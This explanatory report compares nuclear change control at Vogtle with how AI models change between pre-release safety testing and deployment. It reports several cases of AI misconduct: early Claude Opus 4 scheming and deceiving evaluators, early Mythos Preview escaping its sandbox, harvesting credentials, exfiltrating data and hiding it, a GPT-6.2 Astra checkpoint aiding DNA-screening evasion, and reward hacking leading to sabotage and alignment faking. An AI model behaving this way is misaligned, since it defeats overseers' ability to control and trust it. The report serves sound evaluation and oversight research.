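Power companies applied for licences before the NRC had decided on Westinghouse's request to amend the AP1000 design. The application for two of the reactors at Vogtle, a nuclear plant in Georgia, cited both the certified design and the pending request, according to an NRC safety evaluation. The agency issued the licences on 10 February 2012, six weeks after publishing the amendment. The NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* lists Revision 19 as the version the licences incorporate, so the reviewed and licensed versions matched on paper.

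Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* reports that designers and customers had begun collecting design changes before the NRC approved the certified version. They had found mistakes and features that would be difficult to build. The NRC therefore approved a baseline design that its users already knew they would have to revise.

According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), the agency had completed 222 licensing actions for the two reactors by 9 August 2023, including 195 requests to amend the licences, or about 17 a year. For 104 of those requests, the owner also needed an exemption from Tier 1, the part of the design meant to be most stable.

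The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 in 2016. NRC managers then set a goal of completing 90% of reviews within 180 days, and reviews became faster. Over the whole project, 63% took less than 180 days. These figures are counted from the date the NRC accepted a request as complete. Roberts's 2022 presentation for the plant's owner, *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, counted from submission and reported an average of 223 days, which better reflects how long a builder had to wait.

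The NRC concluded that it had not unnecessarily delayed construction, since it approved most requests by the date the owner had asked for. The agency was assessing its own work, and it did not count the effort of preparing the requests or of planning construction around them. The owner's complaint was limited to changes with minimal safety significance, for which Roberts asked for a faster process.

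The checks on the finished plant changed too. Unit 3 began with 875, and the NRC approved amendments that deleted or combined them until 398 remained. Roberts considered some of them redundant, and the NRC acknowledged that unclear wording had caused disputes. Combining two checks does not necessarily reduce what inspectors examine, but it does mean that an owner may revise the checks as well as the plant. Because the list was in the licence, the NRC had to approve those revisions.

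The owner performed the checks and notified the NRC when each one was complete. NRC staff reviewed every notice and independently inspected a sample of the work. By mid-2022, NRC inspectors had spent about 143,000 hours on the two reactors, including preparation, travel and paperwork. On 3 August 2022, five days after the owner reported that Unit 3 had met all its standards, the NRC confirmed this and cleared the reactor to load fuel. It cleared Unit 4 on 28 July 2023.

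### How the NRC's rules changed in 2025 and 2026

A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and limit the design changes it could demand once construction was under way. In March, the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, a new licensing framework that allows more flexibility for designs supported by risk analysis. In *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects that applicants will need robust change control to preserve the approved safety margins.

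The NRC proposed a broader overhaul on 1 July 2026. Under the proposal, owners could depart from some Tier 1 design descriptions without an exemption, as POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains. They could also use estimates of accident risk to show that a change was minor enough to make without approval, and adopt some new methods of analysis if the NRC had approved their process for testing such methods.

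The NRC justified the Tier 1 proposal partly by saying that some of Vogtle's requests "may not have been important to safety". That supports faster treatment of trivial requests, but the agency has not said how many of the 104 exemptions were trivial. The risk-based test could improve on a vague judgement about what counts as minimal, but it depends on the owner's risk model, which could miss the same interaction the engineers missed. The NRC's chairman said in July that the commission aimed to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

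The Department of Energy and the Department of War can authorise demonstration reactors outside the NRC's system. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use test results and analyses from those projects to support commercial applications. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify any differences between the two reactors in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

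The NRC also updated the AP1000's certification. World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026) reports that the agency let Westinghouse apply for renewal well before the certificate expired so that it could include lessons from Vogtle. In October the NRC announced that it had renewed the certification until 2066 with the resulting changes. *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026) explains that the next builder could cite the reactor as built instead of asking again for changes the NRC had already approved.

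The NRC tried to renew the certificate through a fast procedure for rules it expects to be uncontroversial, publishing a final rule together with a matching proposal. It withdrew the final rule on 4 December 2026 after an objection to the proposal during public comment, as EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* (2026) reported. The existing certificate remains valid but still describes the 2011 design, so for now the official baseline is older than the reactors operating at Vogtle.

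### Where change control falls short

In both industries, the maker or owner usually judges first whether a change is important enough to need approval. This is hard to avoid, because its engineers see the change first and a regulator could not examine every change. If the judgement is wrong, the regulator may not hear about the hazard, as happened with MCAS. A complete list of changes, including those the maker considers minor, guards against this by letting the regulator sample them and challenge the maker's reasoning, as long as the regulator has staff with the time and expertise to do so.

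Small changes can also add up. If ten changes each raise the chance of an accident by 5%, together they raise it by about 63%. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses has a similar weakness. It treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the legal limit, subject to a further cap. Each accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next. Under the one-tenth test alone, seven changes could use more than half the original margin without needing approval.

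Comparing the latest design with an older fixed version, as well as with the previous one, would expose gradual drift. The FAA's advisory committee proposed a similar comparison for deciding when an aircraft needs a new type certificate. The agency would compare the resulting aircraft with a designated reference design instead of considering only the latest proposed change. This would catch gradual growth in weight or power more reliably than an unexpected interaction between two systems, which someone would still have to look for.

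Strict control also has drawbacks. At Vogtle, the owner sometimes needed a licence amendment to edit a bibliography, because the NRC had marked the whole document as Tier 2*. The agency later let the owner use criteria to decide which Tier 2* changes needed approval. An engineer who expects to wait several months may also keep an adequate part instead of proposing a better one. The Vogtle records show wasted effort more clearly than lost safety improvements, because nobody files a request for a change they have decided not to make.

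Rules can also obstruct repairs when they don't fit the situation. In early 2023, workers found leaks and vibration in pipes at Unit 3 after loading fuel but before the reactor's first startup. The operating limits required them to move the plant into a different shutdown state before making repairs. Those limits were written for a core that had been running at full power, but this one had never run and posed much less danger. The NRC issued two urgent amendments to allow the work, and the owner asked for more suitable startup limits before Unit 4 reached the same stage.

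The NRC also found a way to reduce construction delays while keeping the final decision on design changes. An owner could ask whether the agency objected to starting work on a change while the full review continued. If it didn't, builders could proceed at the owner's risk, but they had to restore the licensed design if the agency later rejected the license amendment. This is safe only while the change can still be undone and the unfinished plant cannot hurt anyone.

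## How do AI models change between safety testing and release?

A developer can keep training a model after outside testers receive a checkpoint, and can change the software around the model even after training stops. The released version may therefore differ from the reviewed version in its weights, its safeguards, or both. In October 2026, OpenAI gave a testing group a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that, with its biology filters off, almost never refused requests for help evading DNA screening. The group reported this, and a week later OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

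Several of the documented changes made a model safer in this way. The public record is too incomplete to show how often models change before release or how often they get worse.

### Changes to the weights

Training often continues while outsiders test the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer may use this late in a project to improve coding or tool use. Safety training uses similar methods with different examples, and might reward the model for refusing to help make a weapon and for answering a harmless medical question. A few more days of either kind of training can change behaviour that testers have just measured.

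Boeing's engineers could state the increase in MCAS's authority in two numbers, but nobody can describe a training update so briefly. An update makes billions of mostly small adjustments to the weights that the testers had. The developer can calculate these adjustments exactly by subtracting the tested weights from the released ones, but someone has to test the released weights to find out which behaviours changed.

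Developers save many checkpoints and may train several variants side by side before choosing a launch candidate, the version they expect to release unless a late problem appears. Choosing a version doesn't change its weights, but the company may choose one that outside testers never saw.

Before release, a developer may compress the model so that it runs faster and on fewer chips. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely by rounding it to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, using 8 bits per weight gives 256 possible values, about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, and rounding can move a weight by up to about 0.07. Most answers stay the same, but if the model was close to undecided between refusing and complying, rounding can change which it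 does.

A developer can instead train a smaller model to imitate the large one, which is called distillation. The smaller model has its own weights, so testing only the large model leaves the smaller one untested.

### Changes around the model

A customer's request passes through other components before and after it reaches the model's weights. One is the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks) for Anthropic's June 2026 model of the same name, describes weaknesses in child safety and some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm that were worse than before. Anthropic largely fixed these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and planned to address them through training in later models.

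The model's weights did not change. Companies that build products on the model write their own system prompts, so their users would not automatically benefit from a change to the developer's prompt. A developer's documents can also describe outdated safeguards. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic noted in the changelog that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

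Tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code let a model act as well as write. With poor tools, a model may perform worse than its weights allow. In a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of participants ran into operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to particular product features and tools, according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The same weights might have done better with tools that worked properly.

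The reasoning budget limits how much a model may write for itself before it answers. A larger budget costs more and usually helps with hard problems. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's published scores use each model's highest effort setting unless it notes otherwise. A customer who picks a cheaper setting gets the same weights but may get worse answers. Companies also sell some configurations that their test reports leave out. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

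Content filters, or classifiers, are separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Testers often work with the filters off. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI gave some GPT-5 testers a "helpful-only" version with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. Testing this version shows what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards. Ordinary customers never receive it, so in these tests the reviewed version differs from the released one on purpose.

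| Stage | What changes | Does it alter the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Further reinforcement learning | Skills and habits | Yes |
| Safety training | What the model refuses and how it behaves | Yes |
| Choice of candidate | Which saved checkpoint the company releases | No, but the released weights may differ from those tested |
| Compression | Precision of the weights, or the whole model if the developer uses distillation | Yes |
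| System prompt | Standing instructions | No |
| Tools | What the model can do outside the conversation | No |
| Reasoning budget | How long the model works on an answer | No |
| Content filters | Which requests and answers get through | No |

### OpenAI's o1 and its two checkpoints

OpenAI tested both a near-final checkpoint of o1, a model designed to reason at length before answering, and the version released on 5 December 2024, according to the *Scope of testing* section of the o1 system card. Between these versions, OpenAI did more post-training to make the model better at following instructions and formatting its answers. The base model, the product of the main training run, stayed the same.

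OpenAI divided its tests of o1 between a near-final checkpoint and the version released in December. It used the December version for its standard safety evaluations, its tests in several languages and its study of the reasoning that o1 writes before answering. Outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, worked on the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI also used that checkpoint for its preparedness evaluations, which measure dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons, so it did not run its tests for the most serious risks on the released version.

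OpenAI decided that the earlier test results still applied because the improvements were incremental. It made this argument in one sentence and gave no measurements to support it. It also warned that the model could perform slightly differently in everyday use because of system updates, final parameters or the system prompt.

### What outside testers received in 2025 and early 2026

Public documents give different figures for how long METR worked on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. A list by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes 15 days from OpenAI's system card and three weeks from METR's report. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The two figures may cover different parts of the work, and neither shows which checkpoint METR used. The record for GPT-4.5, from February, is clearer because OpenAI stated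 that METR had "an earlier checkpoint" for seven days.

In May 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it and reported that it had largely fixed the problem. The two findings are compatible because they concern different weights, but the second came from the company that wanted to release the model.

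For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups a better basis for comparing versions of the model. They had both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute. A tester with access to both can measure the differences instead of relying on the developer's description. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and reported preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

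Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before release. Apollo also tested a pre-release snapshot. The outside groups sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them and compared them with its own results on the snapshots and the final version. This makes it possible to trace a problem from the early snapshot to the release, although Anthropic did the final comparison itself.

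Google DeepMind gave the outside groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview dated 05-06, with the safety filters off. The groups could send it questions but not examine its weights. Google did not name them, so others cannot ask them how the preview compared with the final model.

Testers may have to choose between having enough time and testing a version close to the final one. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. If a company wants to release a model soon after training ends, a tester who needs four weeks must start on an unfinished checkpoint. A tester who waits for the launch candidate may have only a few days. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026.

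Apollo received a first checkpoint of that model on 24 January and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. A new checkpoint is closer to the final model, but testers must choose between finishing their work on the old one and starting again.

### GPT-6.2 Astra before and after a tester's report

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest recent account of a model changing before release. SecureBio, which studies how people could use AI to misuse biology, received the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

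SecureBio tested several variants built on one underlying checkpoint. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses classifiers to block requests that the model might answer. One variant had the biology classifiers turned off. A "railfree" variant had neither protection, and three others had the full safeguards that OpenAI planned for customers.

The safeguard problem appeared in a test called Advanced Screening Evasion. DNA synthesis companies screen customers' orders to avoid supplying material for a biological weapon. The test measures whether an AI agent can get past the screening software, and SecureBio also recorded how often each variant refused to try.

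| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Biology classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards (three variants) | 100% |

The 2.1% surprised SecureBio because pre-release checkpoints of earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request with the classifiers off. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio considered this less risky than direct help but warned that a user could apply the same advice to a harmful sequence.

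The variants with full safeguards refused throughout, so the weakness would not have given every customer access to this help. It mattered because attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and OpenAI may turn them off for customers it trusts, which would leave the model's own refusals as the remaining defence.

The classifiers were off, so the new refusals after this fix had to come from the model. OpenAI must have changed either the weights, through extra training, or the instructions that the model received. A tester who sees only the answers cannot easily tell which. A company could use the same checkpoint name in both cases, so the name would not establish whether the weights changed after testing.

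The safeguards changed much more than the measured abilities. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, four of the variants scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. These scores exclude refused questions. The refusal rate ranged from 0% to 100%, so it means little unless the tester also names the variant.

Besides SecureBio, UK AISI and Apollo examined OpenAI's models in this period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes their evaluations of whether the model behaved as its developers intended. Employees may also use a model well before its public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on release day, has a separate section on the use of the new models inside the company. Outside groups finished their safety tests of GPT-5 only after broad internal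 deployment. Employees can therefore already be using an early checkpoint for work while testers still treat it as a draft of the product.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, changed in behaviour and ability before Anthropic finished it. Early versions broke out of the closed environments they were supposed to work in, collected login details, sent out data without permission and deliberately covered up what they had done. The final model did these things far less, according to *Overview*, a summary of its system card.

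The model's abilities also changed. UK AISI first reviewed an early version, and *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on UK AISI's later report, describes a "substantial gap" between that version's abilities and those of the final version. A model can become better behaved without becoming less capable. Anthropic decided against a general release because the model's capabilities had increased so much, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

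Anthropic later began releasing one set of weights in two forms. Fable is for the general public and has strong biology and cybersecurity filters, while Mythos is for vetted organisations and has looser filters. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that it ran most of the evaluations itself, on the final snapshots unless it specified otherwise. Outside evaluators received "different iterations of the model", which could include versions with safety training, without it, or both.

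The versions tested that were closest to the released model were therefore in Anthropic's own tests. Outside groups' results may still apply to the released model, but readers have to check which version each group tested. For example, METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. That agreement is stronger evidence about the released model if METR tested a version close to it.

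Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one part of the card as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, and in another as having none. This is probably because the company tested the weights without filters but gives vetted customers a version with only some of the filters removed. If so, Anthropic's tests of Mythos show what the weights can do, and the customers' version is somewhat more restricted.

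Filters can also change between releases independently of the model's weights. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, although the weights were new. It adjusted other filters so that they blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Mythos 5.1 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its system prompt included safety instructions. Testing the weights alone would have missed both effects.

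Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic published Fable's benchmark scores with the safeguards on unless it noted otherwise, which is closer to what the public uses. It also introduced an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

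The 5.2 system card has sections on METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 and on work by UK AISI. Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these cards, found no meaningful differences between its introduction and earlier ones. Anthropic explained its use of snapshots in the introduction to the 5.1 card, so it probably used them the same way for 5.2. If so, the company's own tests would mostly describe the final snapshot, while outside testers may have had an earlier one.

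### The main cases compared

The table leaves out models for which the public record gives little more than the length of access.

| Model | Version tested early, and by whom | What changed in the released version | What someone tested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Near-final checkpoint, by outside red-teamers and OpenAI | Better at following instructions and formats | OpenAI ran other safety tests on the release, but not red-teaming or preparedness tests |
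| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Early snapshot, by Apollo | Less deception after more training | Anthropic ran its own tests |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Early checkpoints, by METR and others | OpenAI moved to a later checkpoint | Outside groups also had launch candidates |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Early snapshot, by UK AISI; pre-release snapshot, by Apollo | Anthropic moved to a final snapshot | Anthropic compared outsiders' findings with its own results on the final version |
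| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Early version, by UK AISI | Different abilities and less reckless behaviour | UK AISI published a further report |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Different iterations, by outside groups | Final weights with two sets of safeguards | Anthropic ran most of its own tests on the final snapshots |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | One checkpoint with several sets of safeguards, by SecureBio | The model itself refused to help evade DNA screening | SecureBio repeated the refusal test on updated variants |

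In three of these cases, Claude Opus 4, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, the later version was safer in the respect that had worried people. An outside group confirmed the improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The evidence for the other two comes mainly from Anthropic.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their latest flagship model was the version they had used in the final round of safety evaluations. Companies could answer yes, or say that they had modified the model afterwards and whether they had described every change in its documentation.

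Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI all chose the answer "Yes – we released the same model version." Only OpenAI added an explanation. "We ran our evaluations on an earlier checkpoint," it wrote, "and then confirmed our automated evaluation results on the final checkpoint."

OpenAI's "yes" is fair if the automated tests count as the final round, but the process it described is weaker than a full evaluation of the released model. OpenAI claimed to have confirmed only the automated results. A computer can quickly rerun an automated test by sending the new checkpoint the same questions and scoring the answers, but people who probe a model by hand for weeks cannot repeat their work so easily. OpenAI had divided testing similarly for o1, when red-teamers worked on the earlier checkpoint.

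The survey had no option for a company that tested one checkpoint thoroughly and another partially. Zhipu AI and xAI may have tested the released weights in full, or they may have done what OpenAI did and not mentioned it. OpenAI's answer looks less tidy than theirs mainly because it gives more detail.

In its next 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that four companies had run their final safety evaluations on the version they released: Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5), xAI (Grok-4) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM-4.6). It had no such entry for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, though these companies may still have released the version they tested.

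These entries are also consistent with outsiders receiving early versions. Anthropic could have given UK AISI an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and then run its own final evaluations on the released version. A company's "yes" refers to the last tests before release, and an independent group may have run none of them.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

Four of the eight companies said they release what they test, and no answer is recorded for the other four. It would be misleading to conclude that half of the companies release what they test, because the "yes" answers are self-reported and the missing answers can't be counted as "no".

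The count also depends on what qualifies as a change. If a new system prompt or filter setting is enough, nearly every released model differs from some version that testers used. If only changes to the weights matter, a researcher needs to know exactly which weights each tester had, and terms such as "early snapshot" and "pre-release checkpoint" do not specify this. An early snapshot might be separated from the release by a day of minor training or by weeks of major work.

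The published cases are not a random sample either. miclchen's list includes only models with a known or approximate testing period, and miclchen cautions that they may not represent the industry. Companies also influence what testers publish. For GPT-5, evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish work from the confidential period before release, and OpenAI had the final say over which excerpts appeared in its system card. Evaluators could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model.

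Companies have more reason to approve the publication of a case in which they fixed a problem than one in which they left it alone, so published cases probably overstate how often the later version is safer. Nobody can calculate the size of this bias without the unpublished cases.

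## Can results from an early checkpoint be applied to the released model?

Some early results apply to the released model, but most need checking. If testers find that a checkpoint can help someone make a weapon, the released model probably can too, because later training usually adds skills or teaches the model to refuse without removing the skill. A finding that the checkpoint lacks this ability, or refuses to use it, is less likely to hold for the released model. In one open model, the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers doubled between an intermediate checkpoint and the release.

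### The carry-over argument at its strongest

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50% on a test of weapons knowledge, and outside testers measure 20% on an early checkpoint. The developer trains the model for three more weeks and releases it. It can give four reasons for applying the early result to the release:

- Both versions have the same base model, which supplies most of their knowledge.
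- The later training was short and had a harmless purpose, such as neater formatting.
- The early score was so far below 50% that a modest gain would not reach it.
- The developer repeated the most important tests on the released version, and the results matched.

Each of the four reasons makes up for a weakness in another. If the later training changed more than the developer expected, the margin should cover the difference. If the margin was too small, the repeated tests should reveal it. But all four can fail together if training changes something nobody measured.

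A developer could avoid having to argue that early results still apply by testing only the version it plans to release. That gives direct evidence, but it means delaying the launch or rushing the tests. Testing an earlier model and leaving a safety margin eases the time pressure, but the developer then has to predict how much the model will improve.

Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a margin called a "safety buffer". The company may test more often, or adjust the score that triggers an alert, if models improve faster than the buffer allows for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such documents, calls for a more explicit explanation of how the buffer accounts for post-training improvements. The problem is greater for reasoning models, because a larger reasoning budget can shrink the buffer without further training.

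It must also cover measurement error. On a test with 100 questions, a measured score of 20% is accurate to within about 8 points, so the true score could be 28%. That leaves 22 points of room instead of 30.

A margin works for abilities that grow gradually, but refusal rates can change abruptly. With its biology filters off, the first GPT-6.2 Astra checkpoint refused requests for help evading DNA screening 98 percentage points less often than its predecessors, a drop no reasonable margin would have covered.

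### Capability, refusal and safeguards move separately

Testers may want to know what a model can do, how often it refuses, or how well the surrounding filters stop it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that companies should report results both with and without protections, because either set alone can mislead. The table's first two columns follow their reasoning, and the third adds what later training could do.

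| Early finding | What it suggests | How later training could change it |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability, strong refusal | Low risk, even if someone gets past the refusals | New skills would leave refusals as the main protection |
| No dangerous ability, weak refusal | Possibly safe to release | New skills would make the model dangerous at once |
| Dangerous ability, strong refusal | Possibly safe if the company keeps the weights secret | Weaker refusals would expose the ability |
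| Dangerous ability, weak refusal | Unsafe without stronger protection | More safety training could improve refusals but leave the ability in place |

Further training doesn't change the filters, but they can become less effective if the developer loosens them or if the new model words dangerous answers in ways the filters don't detect.

Developers often train skills and refusals together, so they may have to build a "helpful-only" version, without the refusals, for capability tests. Applying that version's results to the released model then requires a small separate argument that the released model has the same abilities, even when it refuses to use them.

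Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, showed that refusals can change while ability stays almost the same. They studied VibeThinker-3B, a small model that its developers had trained from an ordinary chat model to reason better. On 200 harmful requests, with eight attempts at each, 10.5% of the ordinary model's responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4% of VibeThinker's. The researchers then trained VibeThinker on only 30 requests, half of them harmless. Its unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, while its score on a maths test went from 93.0% to 92.5%. The same AI model graded responses in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may be specific to that grader.

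A model can also become less cautious as it becomes more skilled. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) compares three successive checkpoints of a Llama model on the same 1,000 examples. The model's "evidence recall" rose from 11% to 49% and then 87%, while its recall for cases in which it should have chosen to ask fell from 49% to 4% and then zero. Testers with only the first checkpoint would have reported a habit of asking that the final model had lost, although nearly all of the decline was visible by the middle checkpoint.

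### What a shared base model settles

Some behaviour comes from the base model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. It tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence endorsing one of the options.

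Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to someone who admitted to being usually wrong, and the models post-trained from it ranked sources in the same order. Testers could have applied that finding to the released model. But post-training changed how models responded when the user objected only after they had answered. Base models mostly kept their answers if the objection gave no reason and named no alternative, while every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model did.

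The researchers also showed why counting changed answers can mislead. They measured how far the model's own answer led the suggested one, and how much of that lead the suggestion removed. The model switches only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. Post-training made the models more confident in their answers, so a released model may switch less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

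Refusals are even harder to predict from a shared base model. Latif and colleagues tested five versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models. The developers had made these versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same base model with different goals. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions and 55.7% for the version trained for general use.

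### How much a little more training can change

OLMo 3's developers also published checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate good answers. The second, preference training, uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the third is reinforcement learning. The Instruct model answers directly, while the Think model writes out its reasoning first. Latif and colleagues gave each checkpoint 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and had another AI model judge the answers.

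| Checkpoint | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning (final) | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Testers who received the Instruct model after supervised fine-tuning would have reported an unsafe rate of 4.8% on AILuminate, half the final model's rate. On SORRY-Bench, the same two checkpoints differed by about four requests out of 436, which could easily be chance, so someone who repeated only that test would have concluded that nothing had changed. The rates also didn't move steadily in one direction, so testers could not have predicted the final figures by extending a trend.

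With the weights unchanged, turning on reasoning in Qwen3, another open model, raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes the researchers tested, with increases of 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. A refusal result from one reasoning setting may therefore not apply to another.

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave violent advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to 20% of a selected set of harmless questions, compared with none before the training. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

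These models usually continued to refuse openly harmful requests. A re-test that measured only refusals could therefore have passed them.

The purpose of the code mattered as well as its content. Models trained on the same flawed code didn't become broadly misaligned if the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. So if a developer describes its later training as "more coding examples", a reviewer learns little about the likely effect on behaviour.

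Betley and colleagues also tested checkpoints of a smaller model every 10 training steps (updates to the weights). For roughly the first 40 steps, models being trained on insecure code and on secure code scored about the same on the misalignment tests, so testers with a checkpoint from that period would have had no warning of the later misalignment.

These rates do not predict ordinary drift, because no developer would knowingly train a commercial model on thousands of sabotaged answers. But a similar effect can arise in more realistic training. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and others in which models learned to exploit flaws in how real coding tasks were scored. The models then misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage and pretending to accept their training.

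*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that what AI agents learn in safety training may survive later training for helpfulness. The researchers scored the agents on 72 new tasks with a different AI grader from the one in training, so that agents could not succeed merely by learning the training grader's quirks.

Developers may also be able to prevent emergent misalignment if they expect it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking one pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same pattern to the original model produced broad misalignment without any training. The original model evidently already had the potential for this behaviour, so a later model built from the same weights could still show it.

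### Measuring how far two versions differ

Comparing overall scores can hide changes that cancel each other out. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, proposed a simple measure of drift, the probability that two versions produce different outcomes for the same request. For a reviewed version A and a released version B:

D = P[outcome of A on request x ≠ outcome of B on request x]

Here x is a request drawn from those users are likely to send, and the outcome is a category such as "comply" or "refuse". Testers estimate D by giving both versions the same requests and counting how often the outcomes differ.

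Suppose they use 10,000 requests. Version B refuses 30 that A answered, and answers 20 that A refused.

- D = (30 + 20) / 10,000 = 0.5%
- Change in refusal rate = (30 − 20) / 10,000 = 0.1 percentage points

B looks slightly more cautious by its overall refusal rate, but the 20 newly answered requests could matter more than the 30 new refusals. If all 20 came from a group of 200 weapons requests that A had always refused, the refusal rate for that group would have fallen from 100% to 90%.

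Testers still need to read the answers, because D measures how much changed but not whether the change was bad. Some of the 30 new refusals may be fixes. D also does not count changes within a category, such as when both versions comply but B gives more useful instructions for an attack.

D also needs a baseline, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a certain request each time, two runs of the same version will disagree about 2% of the time. A measured D of 0.5% could be entirely noise. Running version A twice shows how much disagreement to expect when the model hasn't changed.

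Even settings meant to remove randomness may leave some. Latif and colleagues tested the same checkpoints twice with such settings. In one run, a retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original's, and in the other it was 5.5 points below. They based their main results on eight responses per request instead.

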